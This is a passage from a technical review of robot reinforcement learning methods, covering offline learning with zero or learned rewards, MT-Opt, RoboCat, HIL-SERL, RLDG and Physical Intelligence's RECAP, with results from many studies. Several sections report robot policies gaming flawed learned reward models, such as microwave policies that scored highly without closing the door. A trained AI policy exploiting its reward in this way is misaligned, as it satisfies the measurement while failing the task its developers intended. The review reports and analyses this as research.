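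Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the reward model and gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero. This can work even though unlabelled successes also get zero. If someone labels a random tenth of the archive in the crooked-grip example, lowering the object appears to succeed 5% of the time instead of 50%, and regripping 9% instead of 90%. Both figures are too low by a factor of ten, so regripping still comes out ahead, and the critic learns from ten times as much data about how objects move as the labelled tenth contains.

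In Yu and colleagues' closest test to DeepMind's setting, a simulated arm learned ten pick-and-place tasks from camera images. Average success was 60.8% with only each task's own labelled data and 67.3% after adding the other tasks' data with zero reward. Adding the same data with its true rewards gave 66.4%, so the correct labels brought no further benefit. Success rose further, to 75.0% with zero rewards and 74.8% with true ones, when they shared only steps that a cautious Q-function rated highly for the target task.

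Labelling data with zero reward can also do harm. With a small labelled set of middling quality and a million steps of random behaviour, the score of a simulated one-legged robot fell from 28.7 to 9.9, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Selecting which data to use raised the score to 33.2. The method worked best when the labelled data was very good or when the unlabelled data was better than the labelled data.

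In several of these tests, zero rewards did better than a learned reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the errors. If every true reward is zero or more, a zero label is never too high, but a reward model can score a bad situation too high, and training then steers the policy towards it. DeepMind's delusions were errors of this kind. But some of the learned models in these tests were trained on only 10,000 labelled steps, compared with up to 240,000 in DeepMind's stacking sketches, so the result doesn't show that DeepMind could have done without its reward model. Annotators also picked some of DeepMind's episodes for sketching because the policy was misbehaving, so the sketched episodes weren't a random sample.

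Another approach keeps the old camera images and replaces the actions. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) starts with a robot that a person sometimes corrects. After more corrections, the method runs later versions of the policy on the old images and accepts a new action only if several versions agree on it. Because those versions may share a mistake, the method trains the policy to stay within a certain distance of the new action rather than copy it exactly. On real tomato picking, this raised success from 40% to 80% with the same human corrections. The method needs no reward, but it depends on the later policies being better than the ones that made the recordings.

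### How accurate a reward model has to be

How well a policy learns from a learned reward depends on how freely it can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Konyushkova and colleagues trained two algorithms on the same learned reward. Policies trained with the D4PG method from 2019 failed completely on all four tasks, although D4PG had learned at least something on each task from the true reward. Critic-regularized regression (CRR) got results close to those it got with the true reward.

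CRR trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those the critic rates higher. In the crooked-grip example, the policy would copy regripping more often than lowering. It couldn't copy the ten untried movements, however highly the critic rated them, because the archive would contain no examples of them. Konyushkova and colleagues also found that very accurate reward models reliably led to good policies, but that some with poor accuracy scores did too.

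Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast with newer models in *Dream2Reward*. They collected 50 demonstrations and 50 rollouts for each of four real tasks and had three reward models score the same episodes. They then trained a critic on each set of scores and used it to steer a cloned policy. Over 200 trials, the cloned policy succeeded 17% of the time on its own, 22.5% with scores from Robo-Dopamine, 28% with Robometer and 34.5% with their own model, Dream2Reward. The differences between adjacent results could be due to chance, but the two best models clearly improved on cloning alone.

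Robo-Dopamine's result is surprising because the policy did no worse than plain cloning, even though Robo-Dopamine scored a random successful episode above a random failed one only 41% of the time, less often than chance. Zhang and colleagues also used Robo-Dopamine to train policies from scratch, online, on two simulated tasks, and those policies solved neither. On one task, closing a microwave, the 20% of training checkpoints that Robo-Dopamine scored highest had a true success rate of 0.5%. The policies had found ways to score well without closing the door. The same online method nearly always succeeded with rewards from Dream2Reward.

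Other work on online training also finds that the reward model's accuracy matters. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the final success rate on three simulated tasks. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), continued training on a flawed reward model's scores made a simulated robot worse at its actual task.

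A poor learned reward can be worse than using no learned reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, trained policies online for 12 simulated tasks, adding each of four learned rewards in turn to the benchmark's own reward. Final success ranged from 13.1% to 94.3%, and two of the four learned rewards produced lower success than the 56.8% reached with the benchmark's reward alone.

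Some offline policies hardly need a correct reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies in simulation for *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, many of them with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On many datasets, the policies trained with these wrong rewards did as well as behavioural cloning or better. This happens because of both the methods' pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic method avoids actions that lead to unfamiliar situations. If recordings stop when a robot falls over, the robot can only remain in familiar situations by staying upright, whatever the reward. The effect was weaker with diverse data, because a policy could then stay within the data while behaving well or badly.

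DeepMind's system had little of this protection, because its archive was deliberately diverse, its algorithm wasn't pessimistic, and most episodes ran close to the full 20 seconds whether or not the robot succeeded. Its reward model therefore probably had to be fairly good. The 2019 tests can't confirm this, since every variant used the same rewards. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, cautions that a better policy does not prove that a reward model measures progress faithfully. As a check, Li, Misra and colleagues recommend retraining the policy with deliberately wrong rewards to see how much worse it performs.

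## MT-Opt and RoboCat: reusing data across tasks on Google's robots

In 2019, DeepMind's team rescored its archive and trained a separate policy for each new task. Two later projects on Google's robots each trained one policy for many tasks. In MT-Opt (2021), a classifier checks each episode against a list of related tasks, so an attempt at one task also counts as a success or failure at others. RoboCat (2023) trains its policy to imitate whatever an episode achieved, which needs much less scoring. Newer systems have replaced both, but several keep parts of them.

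### QT-Opt: one task with an automatic reward

MT-Opt grew out of Google's grasping project. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven arms pick objects out of bins for about 800 robot-hours over four months. The system assigned rewards automatically by comparing two photographs of the bin, one taken after each grasp attempt and the other after the gripper had opened above the bin. If enough pixels differed, the system inferred that an object had fallen in and counted the grasp as a success. Of the 28 failures this test recorded for the best policy, three were actually successes.

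QT-Opt trains a Q-function but no separate actor. To choose a movement, it draws 64 random candidates, keeps the six with the highest Q-values, and draws another 64 from the region around those six.

The policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts when trained only on the 580,000 stored grasps, and in 96% after the robots added 28,000 grasps while training continued. The new grasps made up only about 5% of the data, but failures fell by more than two-thirds. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new grasps corrected over-optimistic value estimates, which the account of extrapolation error predicts.

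They also ran a comparison in simulation that held the amount of data fixed and changed only its variety, which the 2019 DeepMind study had not done. A policy trained on 300,000 steps from a script succeeded 20% of the time, and one trained on 300,000 steps from a half-trained policy succeeded 37% of the time. When half the steps came from each source, the success rate was 86%. Variety alone can therefore matter a great deal, at least for simulated grasping.

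The photographs can't show whether the robot picked up the object someone asked for, or where the robot would have put it. Each new task would have needed its own rule and perhaps another half a million attempts.

### How MT-Opt scores one episode for several tasks

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) replaced the photograph test with a learned success classifier. Its 12 tasks use toy food and a divided plate. One is to lift any object, seven are to lift a particular object such as the carrot or the sausage, and four are to place an object anywhere on the plate or in one of its three sections. The classifier is a single network that takes three camera images from the end of an episode and gives the probability that the robot has achieved each task. The resulting reward is 1 or 0 for the whole episode.

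To create the first training data for a new task's classifier, a person films outcomes without showing how to reach them. For a placing task, one video shows a plate with something always on it, and another shows the plate empty. The person then changes the lighting, objects and background and films another pair, so that the classifier can't rely on them. This takes about 30 minutes per task. Once the robots practise, they reach situations that the videos don't cover, so the team kept labelling images from rollouts and retraining the classifier, much as DeepMind's annotators corrected delusions. Each task ended up with about 5,000 labelled images. Some labels follow from others, since lifting a carrot counts as a success at lifting anything and a failure at lifting a banana.

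Suppose a robot is asked to lift any object and picks up the carrot. The classifier marks the episode as a success at lifting anything and at lifting the carrot, but a failure at lifting the sausage, and a copy goes into the training data for each task. Kalashnikov and colleagues call this task impersonation. They limit it to tasks that need the same skill, so lifting episodes don't count as failed placements.

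The team tested the classifier on images from a robot left out of the training data. The false-success rate was 2% or less on a task's own episodes, but on outcomes from other tasks it rose to 9% for lifting the milk. Only about 2% of the held-out milk images showed a real success, so if the 9% rate applied to all borrowed episodes, a thousand of them would include about 20 real successes and 88 false ones. The final policy still lifted the milk in 51% of attempts, so either the errors were less common in practice or training worked despite them.

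### Easy tasks supply data for hard ones

A robot that hasn't learned to lift objects will almost never lift a sausage, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. The team began with two crude scripts, one that picked up an object about 10% of the time and one that placed an object on the plate 47% of the time. Policies trained on this data soon outperformed the scripts and replaced them for data collection. By luck, these policies occasionally lifted the sausage or placed an object on the right section of the plate. The classifier identified these episodes, which became the first successful examples of the harder tasks. From then on, each robot ran a random lifting task followed by a random placing task, and a motorised bin tipped the objects back for the next attempt.

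Seven robots recorded more than 800,000 episodes over 16 months. Hausman and Chebotar (2021), in *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, put the total at 9,600 robot-hours, equivalent to all seven robots running continuously for 57 days. The data was uneven, with 635,000 episodes for lifting any object and only 4,000 to 6,000 for each of seven harder tasks. The team therefore gave each task an equal share of the training batches and kept the ratio of successes to failures constant.

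To test sharing and rebalancing separately, the team trained six policies offline on the same archive and ran each one 100 times per task. Average success over the 12 tasks was:

| Episodes used for each task | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own only | 32% | 55% |
| Those from tasks with the same skill | 46% | 58% |
| Those from all tasks | 21% | 35% |

The full method had an average success rate of 58%, ranging from 29% for lifting the box to 89% for lifting any object. Hausman and Chebotar emphasise the rare tasks, where it averaged 50%, compared with 1% for separate QT-Opt policies and 18% for a single policy trained on all tasks without data sharing or rebalancing.

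Most of that improvement came from rebalancing. Once the batches were balanced, sharing episodes added only three points on average, which could be chance. On the rare tasks, sharing raised the average of the individual results from 47% to 51%. The larger reported gain, from 42% to 50%, covers only six of those tasks. It omits placing an object in the top-left section, which had only 4,000 episodes and where sharing lowered success from 75% to 53%.

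The team's main example of an easy task helping a hard one has a similar problem. The archive held 12,000 successful sausage lifts, most of which happened by chance when the robot was trying to lift any object. A policy trained only on those and 4,600 failures succeeded 3% of the time, while the full method reached 39%. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the many failures borrowed from other tasks, which often show the robot lifting the wrong object. But the rebalanced policy that borrowed no episodes reached 38%, so training one network on 12 tasks probably helped more than the borrowed failures did. In another test, a 12-task policy placed objects on the plate 85% of the time, compared with 63% for a policy that learned only two tasks from the same episodes.

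Sharing every episode with every task hurt performance. About 5,000 of the 800,000 episodes were attempts to place an object in the bottom section. If all the others count as failures at that task, more than 99% of the failures come from other tasks, mostly lifting, and near misses become a tiny share of the training data. Success at this task fell from 57% to 2%, even with rebalancing.

That seems to contradict DeepMind's result, where policies trained without episodes from other tasks were almost useless. Kalashnikov and colleagues modelled the share-everything policy on DeepMind's method, but two differences may explain the discrepancy. In DeepMind's training, nearly half of each stacking batch came from stacking episodes. DeepMind's sketched reward also scored every frame, so an episode from another task could show partial progress, while MT-Opt gives every failed episode a reward of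 zero.

The archive helped with new tasks. The team added two, lifting a cloth and covering an object with it, and collected 14,000 attempts in less than a day. A policy trained with the archive succeeded at 70% and 44% of attempts, compared with 33% and 5% for a policy trained on the two new tasks alone. Another 16,000 attempts raised the results to 92% and 79%. These last figures came after about 30,000 practice attempts, although Hausman and Chebotar call them "zero-shot", which means without practice at the task.

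### Hindsight goals

MT-Opt can only learn tasks that have a classifier. Hausman and Chebotar also describe Actionable Models, a companion project that used the same recordings without classifiers. Its policy receives an image of the desired scene. During training, an image of a scene the robot actually reached serves as the goal for the steps before it (a "hindsight goal"), so every episode counts as a success at reaching some goal. A Q-function trained only on successes has no examples of bad actions, so the team added artificial ones and trained the network to give them low values.

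*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) combines hindsight goals with imitation and needs no Q-function. The model is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 1.18 billion parameters. It takes in a goal image, camera images and joint readings, and predicts the recorded action. The training set covered 240 tasks and about 4.1 million episodes, of which only 6% came from real robots.

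Suppose a robot tries to put an apple in a bowl but drops it beside the bowl. If the final image becomes the goal, the recording is a valid example of getting an apple beside a bowl, and nobody has to score it. But the drop was an accident, and behavior cloning treats it as the correct way to get the apple there. The episode also doesn't show how to get the apple into the bowl, although the approach and the grasp may still be useful.

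A goal image also shows irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the bowl. When RoboCat trained on a successful episode, half the time the goal image therefore came from a different success at the same task, so the network had to learn what the two scenes had in common. This requires knowing which episodes succeeded, so RoboCat still needs outcome labels. It uses them only to choose goal images, and failed episodes need no reward.

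### How RoboCat practised

The team tested the full cycle on 11 new real-world tasks, mostly lifting fruit and vegetables and building with blocks. People first demonstrated each task, and the team fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on 500 or 1,000 successful demonstrations. The resulting specialist then practised on its own. Google DeepMind's announcement, *RoboCat* (2023), gives an average of 10,000 practice attempts per task. The team then added the demonstrations and practice episodes to the training set and trained a new general model.

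A learned classifier judged whether each practice attempt succeeded. To train it, annotators marked only the moments when a task changed from unsolved to solved or back, so an episode of 1,200 steps usually needed fewer than five marks. The classifier also helped the robots run without human resets. For example, after a robot put a gear on its peg, the system could make removing the gear the next task. But the classifier was only about 90% accurate, so people counted the successes for the published results.

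The specialists produced about 112,000 episodes, and 37,000 of them succeeded. The final model also had about 22,000 successful human demonstrations, or nearly 2,000 per new task, several times more than some of the specialists had needed.

The clearest evidence that practice helped comes from a smaller model. Bousmalis and colleagues trained one version with 500 demonstrations for each of four tasks and another with the same demonstrations plus the practice episodes. The version trained with practice episodes did better on all four tasks.

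The full model's results are more mixed. It lifted peaches in 57% of attempts, compared with 18% during practice, and potatoes in 67%, compared with 28%. But it built three-block towers in only 23% of attempts, compared with 38% during practice. These comparisons are rough because the classifier presumably judged the practice episodes, while people judged the final tests.

Google DeepMind reports a much larger gain, from 36% to 74% on unseen tasks after 500 demonstrations of each. But the later model had also trained on many other new tasks and recordings, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the practice episodes. The team completed only one round of the cycle, so it is also unclear whether a second round would have helped.

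In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023), Eric Jang, who had worked on QT-Opt, praised RoboCat's experiments but doubted that another lab would get the same results, even if it changed only the size of the bin. One of RoboCat's own tests supports this concern. Fixing the pegboard in the middle of the workspace raised a smaller model's success at putting gears on pegs from 38% to 64%, a larger effect than many of the differences between methods in these studies.

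### Repeated stacking without demonstrations

*Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2023) used no demonstrations and concentrated on one difficult task, stacking oddly shaped objects that can slide off or may need turning over first. The benchmark came from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021). A program tracked the coloured objects to calculate the rewards, but the policy received only camera images and readings from the robot's own sensors.

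The work had two rounds, each with a collection stage and an offline training stage:

1. Ten robots learned online from scratch and recorded about 330,000 episodes. They practised six tasks, from opening the gripper to stacking an object and letting go. The policy at the end of this stage stacked successfully 26% of the time.
2. The team trained many new policies offline on those episodes, and the best reached 92%. The highest previous result on the benchmark was 82%.
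3. Running these policies to compare them added about 70,000 episodes, with an average success rate of 61%.
4. The team trained the best policy further on all 400,000 episodes, and it reached 96%.

The jump from 26% to 92% needed no new data. Lampe and colleagues attribute it to training on all the recorded data at once and to a larger network. Choosing the best candidate also helped, since the average one was much worse. The second round's episodes were useful too. In a separate comparison of policies trained from scratch, success rose from 84% with the first round's data to 91% with all the data.

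Collecting 400,000 episodes of up to 20 seconds each takes at most about 2,200 robot-hours, or roughly nine days of continuous running on ten robots. Each training run of the large network took about 18 days on 16 specialised processors, so the computing took longer than the robot work.

The same study tested what failed episodes contribute. A policy that cloned only the successful episodes reached 71%. Reinforcement learning with the same small network reached 86% on all the episodes but only 11% on the successes alone, because without failures nothing corrected the critic's extrapolation errors. The main practical difference between the two approaches is that a critic with no built-in pessimism needs failed episodes and a reward that distinguishes them from successes, whereas imitation does not need failures.

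RoboCat averaged 80% on the same five sets of objects, under a more lenient definition of success. It was also a generalist with far fewer real stacking episodes, so the gap between 80% and 96% doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### What later systems kept

Google continued to use reinforcement learning on robot fleets. *Robotic deep RL at scale* (Levine and Herzog, 2023) describes robots that learned to sort waste and recyclables, and cites the grasping and multi-task projects as forerunners. HIL-SERL also uses learned success classifiers like MT-Opt's, with a robot practising one task under human correction. Learning While Deploying again shares one policy across a fleet, with sixteen robots updating a single VLA.

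Newer VLAs have kept RoboCat's sequence of general training, a limited number of demonstrations and then practice. They usually take written instructions instead of goal images, a change that Bousmalis and colleagues had suggested. The same team named reinforcement learning as a next step, because RoboCat was trained to imitate its practice episodes without any estimate of which actions had helped. Physical Intelligence's RECAP adds such an estimate to a VLA's training and, like the method of Lampe and colleagues, alternates between collecting episodes and training offline.

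## HIL-SERL: learned success classifiers and human corrections during practice

MT-Opt's seven robots practised for 16 months to learn 12 tasks. A single robot can learn one narrow task within hours by collecting episodes, scoring them and updating its policy at the same time. The best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL (2024), short for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning. An image classifier supplies its reward, and a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble. HIL-SERL learned most of its tasks, including fitting memory cards and assembling furniture, in 1 to 2.5 hours each, but every new task requires its own classifier and training run.

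### The USB experiment of 2019

Cabi and colleagues had already tried such a loop when they taught a robot to insert a USB key into a computer. An annotator added more reward sketches roughly every seven minutes, so corrections to the reward took effect while the policy was still learning. The robot reached a success rate of over 80% within eight hours.

The team kept the task narrow. Each 15-second attempt began with the gripper inside a 6-centimetre cube, and an attempt ended with no further reward if the gripper reached the edge of a slightly larger workspace. A safety controller limited the force on the port. The policy used only images from the wrist camera, and its movements were defined relative to the wrist, so it could still insert the key when someone moved the computer.

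The person in this experiment improved the reward model. HIL-SERL also uses corrections to the robot's movements, an idea that comes from imitation learning.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, which asks an expert for the correct action in situations the learner has reached. Suppose a task has T steps and a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Its expected loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. DAgger reduces this bound to about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

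With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 3, the two bounds are 10 and 0.3, leaving out the constant. If the expert can't undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

DAgger is awkward for human experts. In its simplest form, the learner drives the car and the person's steering has no effect, so the person gets no feedback. Another version switches control between the person and the learner at random, which can feel like a delay in the steering and make people overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over. The person watches the policy drive, steers the car back to safety when necessary and then returns control. The method adds only these recoveries to the training data.

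HG-DAgger tested its method on a two-lane road with parked cars to avoid. In simulation, HG-DAgger, DAgger and further cloning all started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned fastest, and DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. HG-DAgger requires a person who can recognise danger and react in time.

Both methods still train by imitation, so neither has a way to make the policy faster than the person. The person has no reason to interrupt a slow attempt that is going well, and makes any correction at their own speed. Imitation also limits precision in fine movements, because the person's corrections are imprecise. *RLDG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared movement commands recorded at almost the same point in an insertion task. The human commands were mostly small and only slightly favoured the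 right direction, while those from a policy trained by reinforcement learning mostly pointed firmly towards the hole.

### HIL-SERL's success classifier

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate success classifier for nearly every task. A person controls the arm and presses a button when the task is complete, which labels those images as successes and all others as failures. A typical training set has 200 successes and 1,000 failures, equivalent to about ten short demonstrations, and takes around five minutes to record. The classifier adds a small network to an image network that already recognises everyday objects.

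The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, but even a few false successes can do a lot of harm. If a classifier mislabeled 1% of images of unfinished tasks as successes, and the errors were independent, about 63% of failed 100-step episodes would contain at least one false success. Real errors tend to cluster in particular situations, so 63% is too high, but the policy can learn to reach those situations, as with DeepMind's reward delusions. For some tasks, the team therefore recorded images that the classifier had got wrong and added them to its training set with the correct labels.

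The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge partial progress. Some tasks add a small penalty for moving the gripper unnecessarily. Speed matters only through the discount factor, which is 0.97 per step for inserting a memory card. On that task, the imitation policy took 8.3 seconds on average and the HIL-SERL policy took 4.8. At ten steps a second, successes after those times are worth 0.08 and 0.23 at the start of the attempt.

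### Practice with a person watching

Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The system stores them separately from the robot's practice data and draws half of every training batch from each. In the memory card task, 20 demonstrations contain at most 2,000 steps, compared with 32,000 steps of practice, so without the fixed split, demonstrations would make up less than 6% of a batch.

When a person intervenes, the correction goes into both the demonstration store and the practice store, while the policy's own actions go only into the practice store. The critic's value estimate for a correction depends on whether it leads to reward. HG-DAgger would copy a clumsy correction, but HIL-SERL can learn to replace it with a better action. Physical Intelligence's RECAP later used interventions to train a VLA.

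People intervene often and for long stretches at first, then more briefly as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the critic overestimate values. This is probably because the training data then contains many bad situations followed by success and few examples of what the policy would have done by itself. In the reported runs, the share of time under human control fell to zero. With HG-DAgger, it did not fall consistently, and the resulting policies got no faster.

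HIL-SERL also limits how hard the robot can press on things while it practices. The low-level controller acts like a spring pulling the arm towards the commanded position, so capping how far that position can be from the arm limits the contact force, even if the policy issues a bad command.

### What it learned, and how fast

The table shows seven of the 12 individually trained tasks, with 100 test attempts for each method and task.

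| Task | Training time | Success: imitation / HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt: imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% / 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% / 100% | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB connector | 2.5 h | 26% / 100% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% / 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% / 100% | 16.1 / 13.6 |
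| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% / 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% / 100% | not reported |

Over all 12 tasks, imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate and HIL-SERL 100%. Average time per attempt fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. A perfect score in 100 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% on any one task, but perfect scores on all 12 tasks make a high average failure rate very unlikely.

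Most of the imitation policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of what the reward adds. Taking over mid-movement is impractical in Jenga and in flipping an object in a pan, so the imitation policies for those tasks used behavior cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

Corrections mattered a great deal on two of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, reinforcement learning inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. But it flipped the object every time, so corrections may be unnecessary for movements so fast that a person can hardly correct them. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

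HIL-SERL learned its USB task in less than a third of the time the 2019 experiment took and reached a higher success rate, even though it also had to pick up the connector. The two setups differed in many other ways, including HIL-SERL's pretrained image network, so the improvement can't be attributed to human corrections alone.

### Specialists as teachers

A HIL-SERL policy is a specialist. Xu and colleagues trained one to put a green pepper in a bowl, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. After they replaced the pepper with a yellow corn cob and changed the tabletop, it succeeded in only 1 of 20. Their method, RLDG, uses specialists to produce training data for a general model.

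They trained each specialist for one to three hours, ran it to record successful episodes, and fine-tuned two general policies on the recordings by ordinary imitation. The policies were OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, and Octo, a smaller model. On the changed pepper task, OpenVLA succeeded in 10 of 20 trials and Octo in four. With data from three specialists, each trained on a different connector, OpenVLA inserted four unfamiliar types of connector in 73 of 80 trials, compared with 49 for the best single specialist.

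The specialists' data was also better than human data. OpenVLA needed 45 specialist episodes to reach 100% success on a VGA connector, compared with 300 human demonstrations. This comparison leaves out the demonstrations and hours of supervised practice needed to train the specialist. The advantage grows if the specialist records many episodes with little help.

To find out why the data was better, the team kept the situations from human demonstrations but replaced the actions with the specialist's. This recovered most of the improvement, so better actions mattered more than visiting different situations. But speed had a drawback. The pepper specialist let go of the pepper as soon as it cleared the edge of the bowl, and the general policies that copied the specialist sometimes dropped the pepper too early.

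RLDG can also restrict reinforcement learning to the hardest part of a task. In an assembly task, people demonstrated picking up the part, and a specialist policy trained with reinforcement learning demonstrated the insertion. OpenVLA trained on this data succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 12 when people demonstrated both stages.

### Recording recoveries from the general policy's mistakes

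Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, start with the general policy instead. Their method has three stages:

1. They freeze a VLA and train a small residual policy, which adds a limited correction to each of the VLA's actions. The VLA's own successful rollouts take the place of human demonstrations, and nobody intervenes during training.
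2. To record data, the VLA runs alone for a random number of steps. The residual policy then joins in and completes the task, so the recordings show how to recover from situations the VLA gets itself into.
3. They fine-tune the VLA on the successful recordings by imitation.

A residual policy needs a base policy that sometimes succeeds. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, a residual policy built on a cloned policy scored 0% on both the memory card and dashboard tasks, where cloning alone did poorly.

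Xiao and colleagues tested the method on a real arm, starting from a VLA fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations. They trained two specialists, a residual policy that had the VLA's help and a policy that didn't. Both reached 100% success within two hours on picking up a cube and inserting a peg, and each then recorded 200 successes. Out of 30 trials, the VLA picked up the cube 30 times when fine-tuned on the residual policy's data, 16 times with the other specialist's data, and 10 times with human demonstrations.

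The typical failure was to push the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Neither the people nor the second specialist had ever moved the gripper into that corner, so their data didn't show how to get out. A specialist's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much another policy can learn from it. The peg task didn't reveal this difference, because all three VLAs succeeded every time.

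Xiao and colleagues trained VLAs on 9 of 90 simulated tasks and tested them on the rest. The success rate on the unfamiliar tasks was 24.4% with the residual method's data, 21.4% with human demonstrations, and 5.6% with the VLA's own unaided successes. The first two rates are too close to show a clear difference. Human demonstrations were better for learning longer tasks that combine several skills.

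In the longest real-world test, two robot arms repeatedly inserted a graphics card into a motherboard and removed it. The researchers split this loop into four stages, trained each for up to eight hours and combined the results into one policy. A classifier detected when to move to the next stage. The robots ran for at least an hour without help. They did not complete every stage on the first attempt, but they could recover and continue.

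### The production line at Longcheer

Jianlan Luo, who led the HIL-SERL work, is also chief scientist at AgiBot. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes a pilot production line at Longcheer, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. AgiBot says its robots there learned new skills in tens of minutes and had a 100% completion rate over extended operation.

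These figures are hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the number of attempts, the length of the operation or how often people helped, and it describes the conditions only as "near-production". It also does not compare the system with a conventionally programmed robot, the main alternative in a factory. The pilot shows that a manufacturer was willing to try the method, but it is much weaker evidence of reliability than HIL-SERL's 100 attempts per task.

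In a later AgiBot announcement, a Longcheer manager says AgiBot's G2 robot joined a mass-production line within four months and met "all key targets". This is a stronger sign of commercial use, but it doesn't show how much of the robot's work depends on reinforcement learning, since a stable line could also rely on conventional programming.

### One classifier and one training run per task

HIL-SERL's speed depends on keeping each task small. The robot's starting position usually varied by only a few centimetres, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. They built longer jobs from short ones. Their motherboard assembly used four policies with scripted movements between them, and the computer started up afterwards. Training the four policies took 6.25 hours in total, and each had its own classifier and demonstrations.

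*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and its successors for using reinforcement learning on a whole task, including parts that don't need it. RLDG's assembly experiment avoids this by using reinforcement learning only for the insertion, but someone still has to choose the difficult stage and train a classifier for it.

Turning specialists into a general policy doesn't remove the work each task requires either. RLDG and the residual method both need a reward for every task they practise, and Xiao and colleagues added false successes to each real-world classifier's training data until the classifier reached 99%. At HIL-SERL's usual 1 to 2.5 hours per task, a hundred tasks would require a hundred classifiers and 100 to 250 hours of supervised robot time. Luo and colleagues suggest pretraining a value function on many tasks so that each new one needs less practice.

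## RECAP: repeated offline training of Physical Intelligence's π*0.6

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, developed RECAP. The method starts with a value function pretrained on many tasks, as Luo and colleagues had suggested. In _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained this value function and a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then improved the VLA on one task at a time, alternating between collecting episodes on real robots and training offline. On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this alternation more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate.

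RECAP stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", and the resulting model is π*0.6. People label each episode as a success or failure, and the failures stay in the training data, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) state in the revised paper they presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference. Some accounts get this wrong, including a July review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), which says that a model labels the episodes and that the failures are then discarded. The difference matters because a method that discarded failures would only be imitating its own successes.

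### One round of practice

Before the first round, the team fine-tunes the pretrained VLA on demonstrations of the target task, so that it succeeds often enough to practise. Each round then has five steps:

1. Robots run the current policy. Some episodes run without help. In others, an operator watches and takes over when the policy makes a mistake, as in HG-DAgger.
2. People judge each episode against several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box. The team combines these judgements into one outcome label, success or failure.
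3. The team fits the value function to every episode collected for the task so far, including the demonstrations.
4. A program uses the value function to mark each recorded action as positive or negative in advantage. Human corrections always get a positive mark.
5. The team retrains the VLA on all the episodes with their marks, and the new policy collects the next round's episodes.

Retraining takes about 200 GPU-hours per round on average on Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 20 to 520.

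### From one label to a score for every action

An outcome label doesn't show which actions led to the result. Researchers call the problem of identifying those actions credit assignment. Physical Intelligence's announcement, _π*0.6_ (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips the portafilter at the wrong angle, it may struggle later to lock it into the machine, even though the mistake was in the grip.

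RECAP first turns the label into a reward for every step. If T is the last step of the episode, the rewards are:

r = 0 at step T, if the episode succeeded

r = −C at step T, if the episode failed

r = −1 at every earlier step

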